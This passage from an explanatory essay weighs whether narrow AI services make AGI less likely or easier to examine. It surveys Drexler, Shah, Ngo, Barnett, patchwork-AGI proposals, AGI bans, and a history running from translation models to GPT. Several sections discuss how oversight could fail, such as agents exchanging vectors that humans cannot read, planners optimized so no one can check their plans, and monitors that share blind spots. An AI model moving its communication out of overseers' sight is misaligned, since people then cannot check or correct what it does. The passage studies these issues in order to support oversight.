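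Much of this gap comes from the model's assumptions. By definition, the number of people limits growth in Tool World, so Sytsma calls the result unsurprising. The model also assumes that agents are safe and can replace people perfectly, and that mass unemployment, political backlash and energy shortages do not hold back growth. If agents needed human colleagues, as studies of current AI suggest, growth in Agent World would probably be much lower. The two worlds are deliberate extremes, so the numbers are better read as an upper bound on the reward than as a forecast.

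Even so, the comparison counts against the idea that assistive tools will satisfy the demand for AGI. The tools raise output in 2045 by 3%, which leaves nearly all of the possible gain to whoever builds agents. But the comparison doesn't refute Drexler, because Sytsma measures the reward for replacing human labor and doesn't compare ways of replacing it. Services that did whole jobs without people would belong in Agent World even if none of them was general.

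Bringing forward by one year the date at which agents can start to multiply is also worth a median of 60% of a year's output, with future gains discounted at 8% a year. Sytsma calculates that choosing Tool World until 2045 would be justified if its unmodelled benefits, such as safety, were worth at least 1.2 to 2.8 times the output of 2025, depending on the planner's attitude to risk. Sytsma considers this a fairly low bar if the alternative carries a risk of human extinction. But companies make the decision, rather than a planner who weighs up the whole economy. A company that builds agents keeps some of the profit and bears only a small part of the risk, so it may build them even when society as a whole would be better off with tools.

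### Permitting narrow AI and forbidding general AI

If market forces alone don't lead to narrow AI, governments could require it by law. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, argue that specialized systems are better for society even leaving aside the risk of catastrophe. They call a system general if outside users can ask it to do many tasks, regardless of its internal complexity.

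El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue for narrow AI mainly on security grounds. A general model needs varied data from across the web, and the more varied the data, the harder it is to find private or malicious material in it. Large models are also easier to corrupt, because a harmful training example is harder to distinguish from a legitimate but unusual one. A component with a single job needs access to very little, which limits the damage if someone hacks it. Their example is SHA-256, which computes a short fingerprint of a file. It does only this, so experts have been able to study it thoroughly for decades, and almost all complex software now relies on it.

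El-Mhamdi and colleagues also consider the case for generality. Overspecialized work bores and harms people, but they see no such problem for algorithms. Companies that combine many products gain from the connections between those products, but their customers then depend on a few suppliers and are exposed to the same security failures. The hardest argument to answer is Stein's paradox, the statistical finding that someone estimating three or more unrelated quantities can lower the expected total error by pooling the data. They reply that this argument ignores the computing that pooling requires and assumes that all the data are safe to learn from. Both replies are fair, but a buyer who mainly wants accurate answers may not care about either.

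Another argument uses David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, which shows why a less capable producer can still be useful to a more capable one. Suppose that in an hour a general model can produce 100 translations or 10 chip designs, and a specialized model can produce 80 translations or 1 chip design. The general model is better at both, but it gives up 10 chip designs for every hour it spends translating, so its owner should leave translation to the specialized model. Narrow systems would therefore still have a market after AGI arrived. This would not prevent AGI, and it would make the general model slightly more valuable by freeing it for the work where its advantage is greatest.

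Existing law may instead favor general AI. El-Mhamdi and colleagues say that the European Union's AI Act, after lobbying by makers of large models, restricts some specialized models more than general ones. They compare this to giving a family doctor more freedom than an eye specialist to operate on an eye.

A ban on AGI would go much further. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes that governments prohibit AI that is smarter than people, autonomous and general-purpose, and that developers build powerful, trustworthy tools instead. He likens this to the limits that governments have set on nuclear technology and on the bioengineering of humans. He presents tools as a way to keep most of what people hope to get from AI, but does not suggest that they would remove the temptation to build AGI.

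In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to impose such a ban in the United States. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity also counts. This definition covers AGI, because AI only has to match human abilities to meet it. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules. People who tried to evade the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty".

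Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes the prohibited system as one that exceeds human cognitive ability. That definition would restrict AGI less than the sponsors' wording does. Cappelletti also considers the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. A similar bill in Britain, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, also has poor prospects, since private members' bills there rarely become law, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

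The sponsors' summary does not mention narrow AI, so the bill appears to permit it by default. This would include AlphaFold, for example, which does not match people across a broad range of tasks. It is less clear whether the bill permits a medical assistant that a company made by restricting a foundation model, because someone might easily modify it to do other work. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. If that is right, the bill would forbid some existing products and permit others, and people use many of these products for narrow purposes.

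### Whether the ban or the narrow AI lowers the chance

In these proposals, an effective ban would lower the chance of AGI even if nobody built another narrow system. Narrow AI would not have the same effect without a ban, but it can help indirectly by reducing what people give up under one, which makes a ban easier to pass and keep. For example, voters may be more willing to give up AGI if they can have new medicines without it.

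Let b be the probability that governments impose a lasting ban, p the probability of AGI if they do, and q the probability of AGI if they don't. The overall probability of AGI is

bp + (1 − b)q.

As an invented example, suppose the chance of a ban on AGI (b) is 0.1, and the chance that AGI is built is 0.1 with a ban (p) and 0.6 without one (q). The overall probability of AGI is then 0.55. If good narrow tools raise the chance of a ban to 0.3 and change nothing else, the probability falls to 0.45. If they also make AGI easier to build, raising q to 0.7, it falls only to 0.52. If they also make the ban easier to break, raising p to 0.25, the probability is about 0.57, higher than the original 0.55.

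The effect on b depends on how much the permitted systems can do. Assistive tools like those in Sytsma's Tool World are easy to distinguish from AGI, but a ban that allowed only such tools would block most of the economic gain, so there would be strong pressure to repeal it. Services as complete as Drexler's would remove most of that pressure. But together they would match people across a broad range of tasks, so a regulator would have to decide whether a collection of permitted services amounted to a banned system.

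## Arguments that general AI built from narrow parts would be easier to examine

If a collection of narrow services amounted to AGI, people could at least see where each service ended and read what passed between them, whereas a single large network has no such boundaries. This is the main reason to expect narrow AI to lead to an AGI that people can examine.

### What separate parts make possible

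Suppose a hospital uses a modular system, made of separate parts with defined tasks and visible exchanges between them. One part reads kidney scans, another summarizes the patient's records, a third proposes a drug and a fourth checks the dose. When a patient gets the wrong dose, engineers can look at what each part received and passed on. If the records mention kidney damage and the summary doesn't, the fault is in the summarizer. They can then test it alone on thousands of records and replace it without changing the other parts. If the hospital had instead trained one network to go straight from scans and records to prescriptions, the engineers would see only the scans, the records and the prescription. Retraining that network to correct one mistake could also change its other answers.

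Drexler argues that separate parts help even if nobody understands the computation inside them, because people can still control what each part learns and receives. A scan reader that has only processed scans contains no information about the hospital's bank accounts. Developers can also keep an ability outside a part. A dose checker that can use a separate calculator throughout its training is less likely to develop its own arithmetic, and people can see every calculation it requests.

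Modular systems can also perform at least as well as other designs. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) describes systems made from language models that different people contributed. These systems beat language models built in other ways by 15.42% at most, including some with more parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) than all 32 contributed models combined. Contributors could also withdraw their models. But each contributed model was an opaque network, so only the way the models were combined became easier to examine.

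### Whether anyone would read the plan

A plan is the most useful exchange between services to read, because people can read it before anything happens. Shah described a pair of services, a planner and an executor. Dai objected that a builder in a hurry would skip checking the plan, and might even optimize the planner to write for the executor instead of for people, which would leave nobody able to check the plan. Shah thought checking plans might become normal practice, because it could be easy and developers would gain little by skipping it.

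Researchers have since begun to measure what developers would gain by letting models communicate without words. A language model computes with vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and converts them into words one step at a time. In latent communication, one model passes its vectors directly to another. In *Beyond tokens*, a survey of eighteen such methods, Liu (2026) calculates that choosing one word or word fragment conveys at most about 17 bits of information, while the vector behind it has room for more than 40,000. Much of that room may hold nothing useful. Skipping the words can also save time. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) reports that compressed vector messages cut the delay in communication between two agents by a factor of up to 24. Liu gives the same example as Shah, a planner that feeds an executor, as a pair of agents suited to this method,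 and describes the channel between them as opaque to humans.

Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *LatentLens* that the speed can come with a serious drawback. They gave seven tests covering mathematics, science, medicine and programming to a chain of four agents that planned, criticized, refined and judged an answer. The agents passed on vectors in one version and text in another. In a third version, the last agent received the earlier agents' instructions but nothing those agents had worked out.

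| Average score | One agent | Four agents, instructions only | Four agents, text | Four agents, vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model (Qwen3-4B) | 77.1% | 79.2% | 80.6% | 72.9% |
| Larger model (Qwen3-8B) | 79.1% | 81.6% | 83.0% | 64.2% |

Passing vectors did worse than passing nothing. On one programming test, the larger model scored 82% with instructions only and 30% with vectors. This supports Shah, since a builder who made the plans unreadable in this way would lose accuracy. But Yang and colleagues tested only one method, which involves no extra training, on small models. Most of the larger model's loss also disappeared when they left out a step that converts the vectors. Developers who train agents to exchange vectors may do better, and Dai's hurried builder would then have a good reason to abandon readable plans.

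### Whether integrated systems would perform better

Shah and Drexler disagree most about whether choosing a modular design would mean giving up performance. Shah expects opaque, integrated systems to eventually outcompete modular ones, one task at a time.

Shah's main evidence is that computer vision, language processing and robotics all improved greatly when researchers replaced hand-designed stages with end-to-end training, in which the whole system learns from the final result. Shah also points to academics who make discoveries by carrying ideas from one field to another, which they could not do if they kept each field's knowledge separate. Third, Shah argues that people's intuitive sense of one another works much better than psychology's explicit theories. People do divide large tasks into parts, but Shah suspects they do so because their brains are too small to manage otherwise.

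This prediction covers only performance on cases like those a system trained on. Shah accepts that a structured system would cope better with unfamiliar cases, which matters a lot to a hospital or an airline.

Drexler denies that anyone can train general ability end to end as a single task. He also argues that an integrated agent seems simpler than separate services only because the mechanism that combines its skills is hidden, and that the same mechanism could combine separate services. For example, services could pass opaque vectors to each other, and developers could jointly train services that often work on the same jobs.

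Shah answered that the more closely developers integrate services in these ways, the less people will be able to understand them. For example, it would be harder to tell what information a service lacks or to notice that it was doing something malicious. This is a strong answer because the integration in Drexler's examples, which may well make modular systems competitive, works by giving up some of the readable exchanges that made those systems attractive.

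Another participant in the discussion pointed out that some designs fall between the two. Suppose a keyboard corrector, a translator and a text classifier all use one language service. Each could send its errors back to that service, which would adjust itself to suit all three. A diagram would still show four separate parts, but they would be learning partly as one system. Shah agreed that the choice is a matter of degree, and expected the exchanges between the parts to become less readable as this shared learning went on.

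Self-driving cars show the same trade-off. According to *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), engineers can interpret the components of a modular driving system, which helps them analyze failures, but end-to-end systems adapt better to complex and unstructured situations. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes combining the two approaches by putting learned components inside an architecture that engineers can still interpret and debug.

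Even if Shah is right, the first AGI could be partly modular. Shah expects integrated systems to need more computing power to overtake modular ones on harder tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) estimates that effective computing power, which counts better chips, higher spending and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the integrated design overtakes the modular one at 10 units of computing power for translation and at 10,000 units for running a company. Starting from 1 unit, the integrated design would take one year to overtake at translation and four years at running a company. If a modular system can run a company after three years, and this is the last ability that AGI needs, then the first AGI will use a modular design for its hardest work. A year later, the integrated design will overtake it, and a company that wants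 the best performance will switch.

### Ngo's dilemma

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo, who had discussed Drexler's model with him several times, described the objection to it as a dilemma in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). If each service is powerful, it is hard to make sure that it is safe, but if each is weak, it is hard to combine them into a system that can compete with a unified agent.

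The dilemma applies to examination as well as safety. If one powerful service devises a complete cancer research program, people can see the request and the finished plan but not the search that produced it. Splitting the planner into twenty weaker services would expose more of that search, but they might produce a worse plan.

Ngo doubts that many complex tasks split cleanly. While writing about Drexler's ideas, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of them in mind and constantly revise it, and could not see how one service would hold that impression while another wrote the essay. Services may also need many of the same abilities, in which case merging them would be more efficient. Ngo accepts that AGI might have modules, but objects to requiring people to specify, or even understand, what each module does and how it communicates. Ngo argues that people aren't clever enough to work out the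 best arrangement and that training would find a better one. Ngo adds that if any useful computation counted as a service, each lobe of the human brain would be one.

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) cites findings that current systems of many agents fail on 41% to 87% of tasks in standard tests, and describes today's models as still fairly poor at coordinating. But the paper's economic model shows how weak specialists could beat a stronger generalist.

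In that model, a team's competence depends on its average scores a and b in two skills, and equals

2 / (1/a + 1/b),

so a low score in either skill holds the team back. A coder who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing has a competence of 1.8, and so does a writer with the opposite scores. Together they average 5 in each skill, and their competence is 5. A generalist who scored 4 in both skills would beat either of them alone and lose to the pair.

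Larger teams can divide work more finely, but they also lose more to poor communication. Imas and colleagues represent how well members coordinate by a number c. In their example, output per member is highest when the team has

1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

members. If c is 0.75, the best size is 6. If c is 0.95, it is 34, and once c reaches 1 there is no limit. A modest improvement in coordination can therefore make it worthwhile to combine many more weak services, which would weaken the second half of Ngo's dilemma. But 6 members form 15 pairs that could exchange messages, and 34 members form 561. The same improvement that makes weak services competitive also gives people far more exchanges to follow.

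Someone or something also has to choose which services to combine for each new task. Ngo argues that a service trained to do this would need broad knowledge of the world and the ability to carry out long plans, so it would be the kind of powerful service that is hard to check. Ngo guesses that Drexler would divide this overseer into bounded services too, which again raises the question of whether the divided version could compete. Ngo's argument does not prove that it couldn't. Services may be able to be both small enough to check and large enough to be useful, and the right size may differ from task to task.

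### Services that share a foundation model

Drexler's report came out in January 2019, a month before OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2, an early foundation model. In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett, who still agreed with many parts of the report, argued that Drexler had missed the importance of such models. Readers of the report might expect companies to train a new system from scratch for every task, which becomes very wasteful when training is expensive. In Barnett's hypothetical example, companies could spend $1 trillion on each task, or spend $999 billion on one general model and then $1 billion to adapt it to each task. Ten tasks would cost $10 trillion with separate systems but about $1 trillion with a shared model.

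Barnett still expects specialized services, because a large general model costs more to run. A company that needs only translation can shrink the model until it does little else, while a company that wants an AI chief executive may want to keep the model fully general. But most important services would be built from a few foundation models, and a flaw in one of those models could spread to every service built on it.

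The services would also share the model's opacity, which weakens two arguments for modular systems. One is that people can infer what information a part contains from its training data. A scan reader made from a foundation model has learned from a large part of the internet, so it may well contain information about banking. The other is that parts can check one another. Suppose a checking service misses 10% of dangerous plans. If a second, independent service also misses 10%, only 1% will get past both. If both services come from the same foundation model and miss the same plans, 10% will still get through. A shared model also makes it easier for services to exchange vectors, which Liu says requires compatible internal representations, among other conditions.

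Barnett notes, however, that only a few companies can afford to train foundation models, which makes development easier to control, and considers this benefit roughly as important as the risk of shared flaws. Researchers who learned to interpret a shared model would also learn something about every service built on it.

In the discussion of Barnett's article, a critic argued that millions of copies of GPT-4 have nearly the same values and memories, so they are closer to one unified agent than to Drexler's varied services. Barnett replied that GPT-4 was a bounded service of the kind Drexler had described and did not coordinate with its other copies to pursue long-term goals. Both points can be true, since the copies may have separate tasks and exchanges that people can read, as Drexler hoped, and still fail in the same way at the same time.

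Drexler reassessed the report in 2023. Language models had developed very differently from anything Drexler had anticipated, since a single general technology now supplied translation, conversation, medical answers and code. Drexler still thought the report's model fitted reality quite well, because general ability makes it easy to produce systems with focused roles. But the report had also argued that a general agent would be more complex to build than a set of services, and Drexler now accepted that language models undercut this argument "significantly (but not decisively)". Drexler thought general agents might be easier to build than the report had suggested, and that their development seemed likely.

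Drexler still expects the most versatile services to interpret what people want and coordinate other models. They would work much like a general agent but be easier to monitor, direct and upgrade. Such oversight remains possible with foundation models, because people can still limit what a service may do and read the messages it sends. But it now depends less on knowing what the service has learned and more on those messages being complete and truthful.

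### Lumpy tasks and lumpy innovation

In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, the economist Robin Hanson distinguishes two reasons why AI might end up in a few large pieces. Innovation is lumpy when progress comes in a few big jumps, which could let one project suddenly leave the others behind. Tasks are lumpy when dividing them among several services would be very inefficient. Hanson had long argued that innovation is rarely lumpy enough for one small project to take over the world, and he reads Drexler's report as a similar argument about tasks. He observes that Drexler, Shah and Ngo all seem to agree that the inside of a service is harder to see and control than the exchanges between services. They disagree about how large the most efficient services would be.

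Foundation models show that innovation can come in large lumps even when the tasks it automates remain separate. Barnett describes the arrival of a general model as one big lump of innovation, contrary to Hanson's prediction, because it makes almost every task cheap to automate at once. Companies can still divide the work among copies of the model, with one translating contracts and another checking code. Barnett's revision therefore leaves open whether the services will be large or small.

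Hanson expects the parts to be smaller than the critics think, and compares them to companies. Marx and Engels predicted that firms would merge into a few giants, but most scholars today don't expect this even without regulation. Firms tend to make the things that need close coordination or are hard to specify in a contract, and buy the rest. Hanson thinks large software systems need internal structure for similar reasons, and that even the best machine learning systems already have a lot of it.

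But the comparison may not hold for AI. Imas and colleagues attribute the limits on human firms to people's limited attention, the difficulty of passing on what they know, and their private ambitions. Copies of one model could share all their working notes and pursue the same objective, so a firm made of them might grow far larger. Hanson is probably right to expect internal structure, but the parts of such a firm would not need contracts or reports that an outsider could read, so outsiders might not be able to understand that structure.

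### General ability that nobody assembles

The arguments so far concern a modular AGI that somebody decides to build. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider how one might arise without anyone deciding to build it. According to their patchwork AGI hypothesis, general ability may first appear in a network of agents that are not AGIs themselves but pass each task to whichever agent has the right skill or tool. If no agent can do a task alone, they can divide it into smaller tasks or work on it together. The paper's authors work at Google DeepMind, one of the companies trying to build AGI.

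Their example is a financial report. Agent A, which organizes the work, asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, Agent D writes and runs code to find trends in them, and Agent A turns the results into a summary. The group can do financial analysis although no member can do it alone. A single current model can now do all four jobs, but the same process could apply to harder work that no single model can do.

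Because the most capable model is too expensive for most tasks, businesses choose cheaper models that are good enough, and developers supply specialized agents for particular needs. Shared protocols, which are rules for exchanging messages, let these agents work together. Tomašev and colleagues name two, the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent. Such protocols let an agent find and use another agent's skills without an engineer connecting the two by hand. The spread of these standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents. If connecting agents remains costly, the network will stay sparse, but if the cost falls to almost nothing, the network could become complex faster than anyone can develop safeguards for it.

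This kind of AGI might arrive without anyone noticing. Developers can test a single model before release, but a patchwork AGI "may lack a clear moment of arrival", because no one releases it. Skills could accumulate gradually, or a better program for distributing tasks could suddenly make existing agents far more capable as a group. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) supports the second possibility with a mathematical model of groups of agents, in which an operator can produce coordinated ability by improving only the routing and communication between agents. Tests of individual agents would not detect the change because no individual agent has changed.

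Gharbawi independently describes a similar process in *The gathering swarm*, an article on a blog for Bank of England staff, and gives the same warning about tests. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that overseers watch the network instead, by tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents complete and looking for clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information and stay together.

Narrow skills may not add up in this way. Genewein and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the patchwork paper, observe that specialization in today's groups of agents is often superficial. The agents are frequently the same general model with different instructions, and the group gains mostly by working on many things in parallel. If that continues, any AGI that emerges will come mostly from the general model, with little contribution from narrow agents.

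If the patchwork hypothesis is right, it supports one part of the three-part claim and weakens another. Narrow agents would lead to an AGI with separate parts, but each useful agent and each protocol connecting agents would also make that AGI more likely.

### Why visible parts may not explain the whole

Tomašev and colleagues hope that a system of many agents would be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators could supervise the exchanges between agents without having to understand an opaque network. They do not expect this to happen automatically, so they propose records that nobody can alter, a verified owner for every agent, limits on what each agent can access, and automatic halts when activity looks dangerous. They also warn that safety checks could make careful agents slower and more expensive than careless ones, so the market would have to reward the checks. If a system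 grew without such a design, only people with access to its parts could examine them, and each part might belong to a different company.

Testing the parts separately is also weaker evidence about the whole system than it seems. If a task passes through 20 parts and each is right 99% of the time, the whole chain is right about 82% of the time, assuming that errors are independent and that one error is enough to spoil the result. Real errors may not be independent, because one part's slightly odd output may be unlike any input the next part was tested on. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) argues that the chains of models, data and software behind AI products are often not truly modular, and that interactions between components make their behavior harder to audit. Some components and connections also change while the system is running, so within a week the system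 may differ from the one an auditor examined.

Gharbawi compares the problem to the 2008 financial crisis, when the behavior of the whole system was hard to predict from its parts. As in other modular systems, people could replace one agent in a distributed AI with little disruption, but there might be no single agent responsible for a harmful result. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an economy of AI agents could behave in ways that no participant can understand.

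Narrow AI can give an AGI parts that people can see, but to examine the system they also need to understand why the parts together produce its outputs, and seeing every part doesn't guarantee that. Suppose 10,000 agents set prices and place orders, and together they cause a shortage of some medicine. Investigators might have every message and find each one sensible, given the information its sender had. They would still have to work out which combination of messages caused the shortage, and whether changing one of them would have prevented it.

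## What past narrow projects passed on to general AI

People have built narrow AI for about seventy years, long enough to check whether any of it helped produce general AI and whether the easiest designs to examine survived.

### The dispute over first steps

Mitchell (2021), a computer scientist, argues in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* that it is a fallacy to treat success at one task as a first step toward general AI. Companies and journalists often do this, and the paper gives three examples: Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997; IBM's quiz-playing Watson; and GPT-3. Mitchell takes the objection from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who denied that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum, where every improvement counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared the idea to treating a monkey's first climb up a tree as progress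 toward a Moon landing. Hubert Dreyfus thought the obstacle was common sense, which a program can lack even if it plays chess well.

Dreyfus was right that a win at chess does not show that AGI is close. But a narrow project can help a general one without being an early version of it. For example, engineers who had built wartime missiles went on to design the rocket that took people to the Moon. We should therefore look in AI's history for what each narrow project passed on, whether a method, hardware, money or people.

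Peter Voss, who helped introduce the term AGI in 2002, expects narrow projects to pass on very little to AGI. In the Towards Data Science article, Voss argues that narrow systems use such different algorithms and data formats that nobody could combine them. Voss also thinks engineers' usual preference for modular components is the opposite of what AGI requires. If so, experience with modular narrow systems would not lead to a modular AGI.

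Voss and Jovanović (2023) argue in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* that narrow work diverts effort from AGI. In what they call the "Narrow AI Trap", a team sets out to build AGI but needs quick results, so its programmers use their own ingenuity to beat a benchmark instead of building a system that can work out solutions for itself. On this view, narrow AI makes AGI by a given date less likely. They also thought language models were extremely unlikely to grow into AGI, though they expected these models to help supply the general knowledge an AGI would need. Progress in language models since 2023 counts against the prediction that they won't grow into AGI, but it doesn't show that the trap is rare, because teams that fall into it leave no general system for historians to find.

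Other people expect AGI to grow out of working narrow systems. In a discussion of the online post *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race*, one participant thought AGI more likely to come from extending a driverless car than from an academic project, because evolution had roughly stacked one narrow ability on top of another. A critic replied that Legoland is made of stacked bricks, but nobody could build it by generalizing from a single brick. Another critic imagined engineers adding modules to the car for walking, stacking objects and playing the guitar. To let it hold a conversation, they would still have to build that ability from scratch, with no help from the driving module. Somebody else suggested that narrow systems won't generalize into AGI but contain parts that people can use to build it.

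The roboticist Rodney Brooks uses driverless cars to judge how close AGI is. He argues that an AGI ought to be able to drive, so if driverless cars are decades away, AGI can't be close. By this reasoning, progress on driverless cars is evidence about when AGI will arrive, whether or not that progress contributes to AGI.

So far, history best fits the suggestion that narrow projects supply parts for general AI. The systems people now put forward as AGI grew out of language models, not self-driving cars, and a central part of those models came from machine translation.

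### From translation to language models

The standard translation systems of the early 2010s consisted of many small components that engineers tuned separately. Researchers began replacing them with a single neural network. Its encoder compressed the source sentence into a fixed-length vector, and its decoder turned that vector into a translation. Long sentences contained more information than the vector could hold, so their translations often went wrong partway through.

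Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, solved this problem with a method called attention. Their encoder keeps a separate vector h for each source word. Before the decoder produces its next word, a small network gives each source word j a score e_j for relevance. The system turns the scores into weights that add up to 1,

w_j = exp(e_j) / [exp(e_1) + exp(e_2) + … + exp(e_n)],

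and the decoder receives the weighted sum w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + … + w_nh_n. Suppose the decoder is translating "European Economic Area" into French and is about to produce *zone*. The weights might be 0.8 for "Area" and 0.1 for each of the other two words, so the decoder receives mostly information about "Area".

Attention raised the network's score from 17.8 to 26.8 on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with human translations. After longer training, the network scored 36.2 on sentences containing only words in its vocabulary. Moses, an older type of system, scored 35.6 on those sentences but scored higher than the network on the full test.

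Bahdanau and colleagues' translation project replaced components that engineers could test separately with one jointly trained network. This made translation harder to examine part by part, but the network's attention weights offered a new way to inspect it. By plotting them, the researchers could see which English word the network had matched with each French one, even where the two languages ordered the words differently.

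Earlier translation systems had added attention to a recurrent network, which processes a sentence one word at a time. Each step needs the result of the step before, so a computer can't do them all at once. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrent part and relied on attention alone. Their design, the transformer, compares all the words in a sentence with one another in parallel. The larger version trained in 3.5 days on eight graphics chips and beat the best earlier English-to-German translation score by more than 2 points. Vaswani and colleagues also suggested that attention might make models easier to interpret.

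A year later, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues at OpenAI used the transformer for something more general. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, they trained one to predict the next word in over 7,000 unpublished books, then adapted it to twelve sets of language tests, including question answering and logical inference, and it set records on nine. Their method of splitting words into fragments also came from translation research, and their version of the transformer came from a project on generating Wikipedia articles. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four researchers, had helped build one of the first neural translation systems.

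Radford and colleagues also tested how much the transformer mattered by replacing it with an LSTM, the leading kind of recurrent network. Their model's average test score fell from 74.7 to 69.1. It fell further, to 59.9, when they kept the transformer but left out the training on books. So at this small scale, general training mattered more than the design inherited from translation, and other researchers had already tried such training with LSTMs.

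OpenAI then pursued generality on purpose. In the GPT-2 paper, Radford (2019) described existing systems as "narrow experts" and set out to build more general ones. OpenAI's *Language models are few-shot learners* (2020) reported that scaling up to GPT-3 greatly improved performance on tasks for which the model had seen only a few examples. Translation research supplied an important part of these general models, but they were built by people who wanted generality and paid to make the models larger.

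The ability to examine a network through its attention weights did not carry over as well. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace tested whether the words with the largest weights mattered most to a network's output. One of their measures was how much the output changed when they removed a word. According to *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), a review of the debate, the weights often didn't match these measures, and quite different weights could often produce the same prediction. In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Serrano and Smith altered the weights in trained networks and concluded that they are only a noisy guide to what matters. Other researchers replied that attention may still explain some models, and proposed tests to identify them.

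Most of these experiments used simple networks with a single attention mechanism. Radford and colleagues' model had 12 in each of its 12 layers, so anyone trying to read it would have to follow 144 sets of weights and the calculations between them.

### Chips made for video games

General models also needed cheap computing. Hooker (2020) uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Deep learning lost out for decades. Researchers invented backpropagation, the main method for training deep networks, in 1963 and had used it in image-recognition networks by 1989, but ordinary processors were poor at the large matrix multiplications that these networks require.

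Graphics chips are good at running neural networks because, like drawing a video game, it involves many simple calculations at the same time. Researchers began to use these chips for neural networks in the 2000s. Hooker compares two projects that solved the same task, recognizing cats. Google's project in 2012 needed 16,000 processor cores, while the other, a year later, needed two processor cores and four graphics chips.

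Engineers began making special chips for neural networks in the late 1980s, but without a consumer market they could not afford to keep improving them. Hooker estimates that developing a new generation of chips costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years. Gamers' purchases covered such costs for graphics chips, so AI researchers did not have to.

Graphics chips show that a product made for one purpose can hasten general AI, but they were not narrow AI. They were made to draw scenery for games, which is not an AI task, and would have existed without narrow AI. Narrow AI contributed later, by bringing in money. Once neural networks had enough commercial uses, which in 2020 were still mostly narrow, chipmakers had good reason to design hardware for them. Developers can train general models on the same hardware.

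The chips favor designs that consist mostly of matrix multiplication, whether those designs are examinable or opaque. Hooker's example of a design at a disadvantage is the capsule network, an image recognizer intended to represent how the parts of an object fit together. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on specialized chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that hardware optimized for transformers could create a similar path dependence by holding back other kinds of language model. An examinable design would have the same disadvantage if it needed unusual calculations, but not if it were a group of ordinary transformers that exchanged readable messages.

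### Expert systems and Deep Blue

Programming tools once favored AI designs that were easier to examine. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most AI researchers wrote explicit rules, and their main programming languages, LISP and Prolog, suited rules much better than neural networks. This work led to commercial expert systems. If a medical expert system recommended a meningitis test, a doctor could find the rule it had used, such as "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, test for meningitis", and judge it.

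Mitchell explains that expert systems failed in unfamiliar situations because the experts who wrote the rules relied on common sense without realizing it, and so never wrote it down. Today's general models inherited little from the design of expert systems.

Expert systems had more effect on funding. In the early 1980s, they were part of a wave of enthusiasm in which Japan and the United States started large AI programs, and the American program funded work on general AI. By the end of the decade, disappointment with expert systems and both programs had led to an "AI winter", in which money and jobs became scarce. Advisers told Mitchell, who finished a doctorate in 1990, not to mention artificial intelligence in job applications. Expert systems may therefore have helped general AI research at first and harmed it later.

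Deep Blue was also fairly easy to examine. It searched a vast number of possible continuations and scored the resulting positions by criteria engineers had built in. Nobody could read the whole search, but an engineer could look up the line of play behind a move and see how the program had scored it. The project attracted money because beating a human champion brought prestige, but its special chess hardware had little use elsewhere.

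In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) recalls that chess researchers who had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game complained that Deep Blue's "brute force" search was not a general strategy. They were right that Deep Blue itself did not lead to more general systems. Large-scale search did prove useful later, but in programs that learned how to judge a position instead of relying on criteria from engineers.

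### From AlphaGo to MuZero

According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and reinforcement learning, nobody could find good rules for judging positions in Go. DeepMind therefore trained AlphaGo on records of human games and on games against itself. It gave each of AlphaGo's successors less knowledge about the game.

| Program | What the developers supplied | Games |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Human games, the rules, the symmetries of the board | Go |
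| AlphaGo Zero | The rules, the symmetries of the board | Go |
| AlphaZero | The rules | Chess, shogi, Go |
| MuZero | The moves available at each turn, and the results of play | Chess, shogi, Go, Atari video games |

MuZero had to learn what would follow from a move, which earlier programs could work out from the rules. Removing built-in knowledge did not make the programs weaker. AlphaZero slightly outperformed AlphaGo Zero at Go without using the board's symmetries. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero also beat Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

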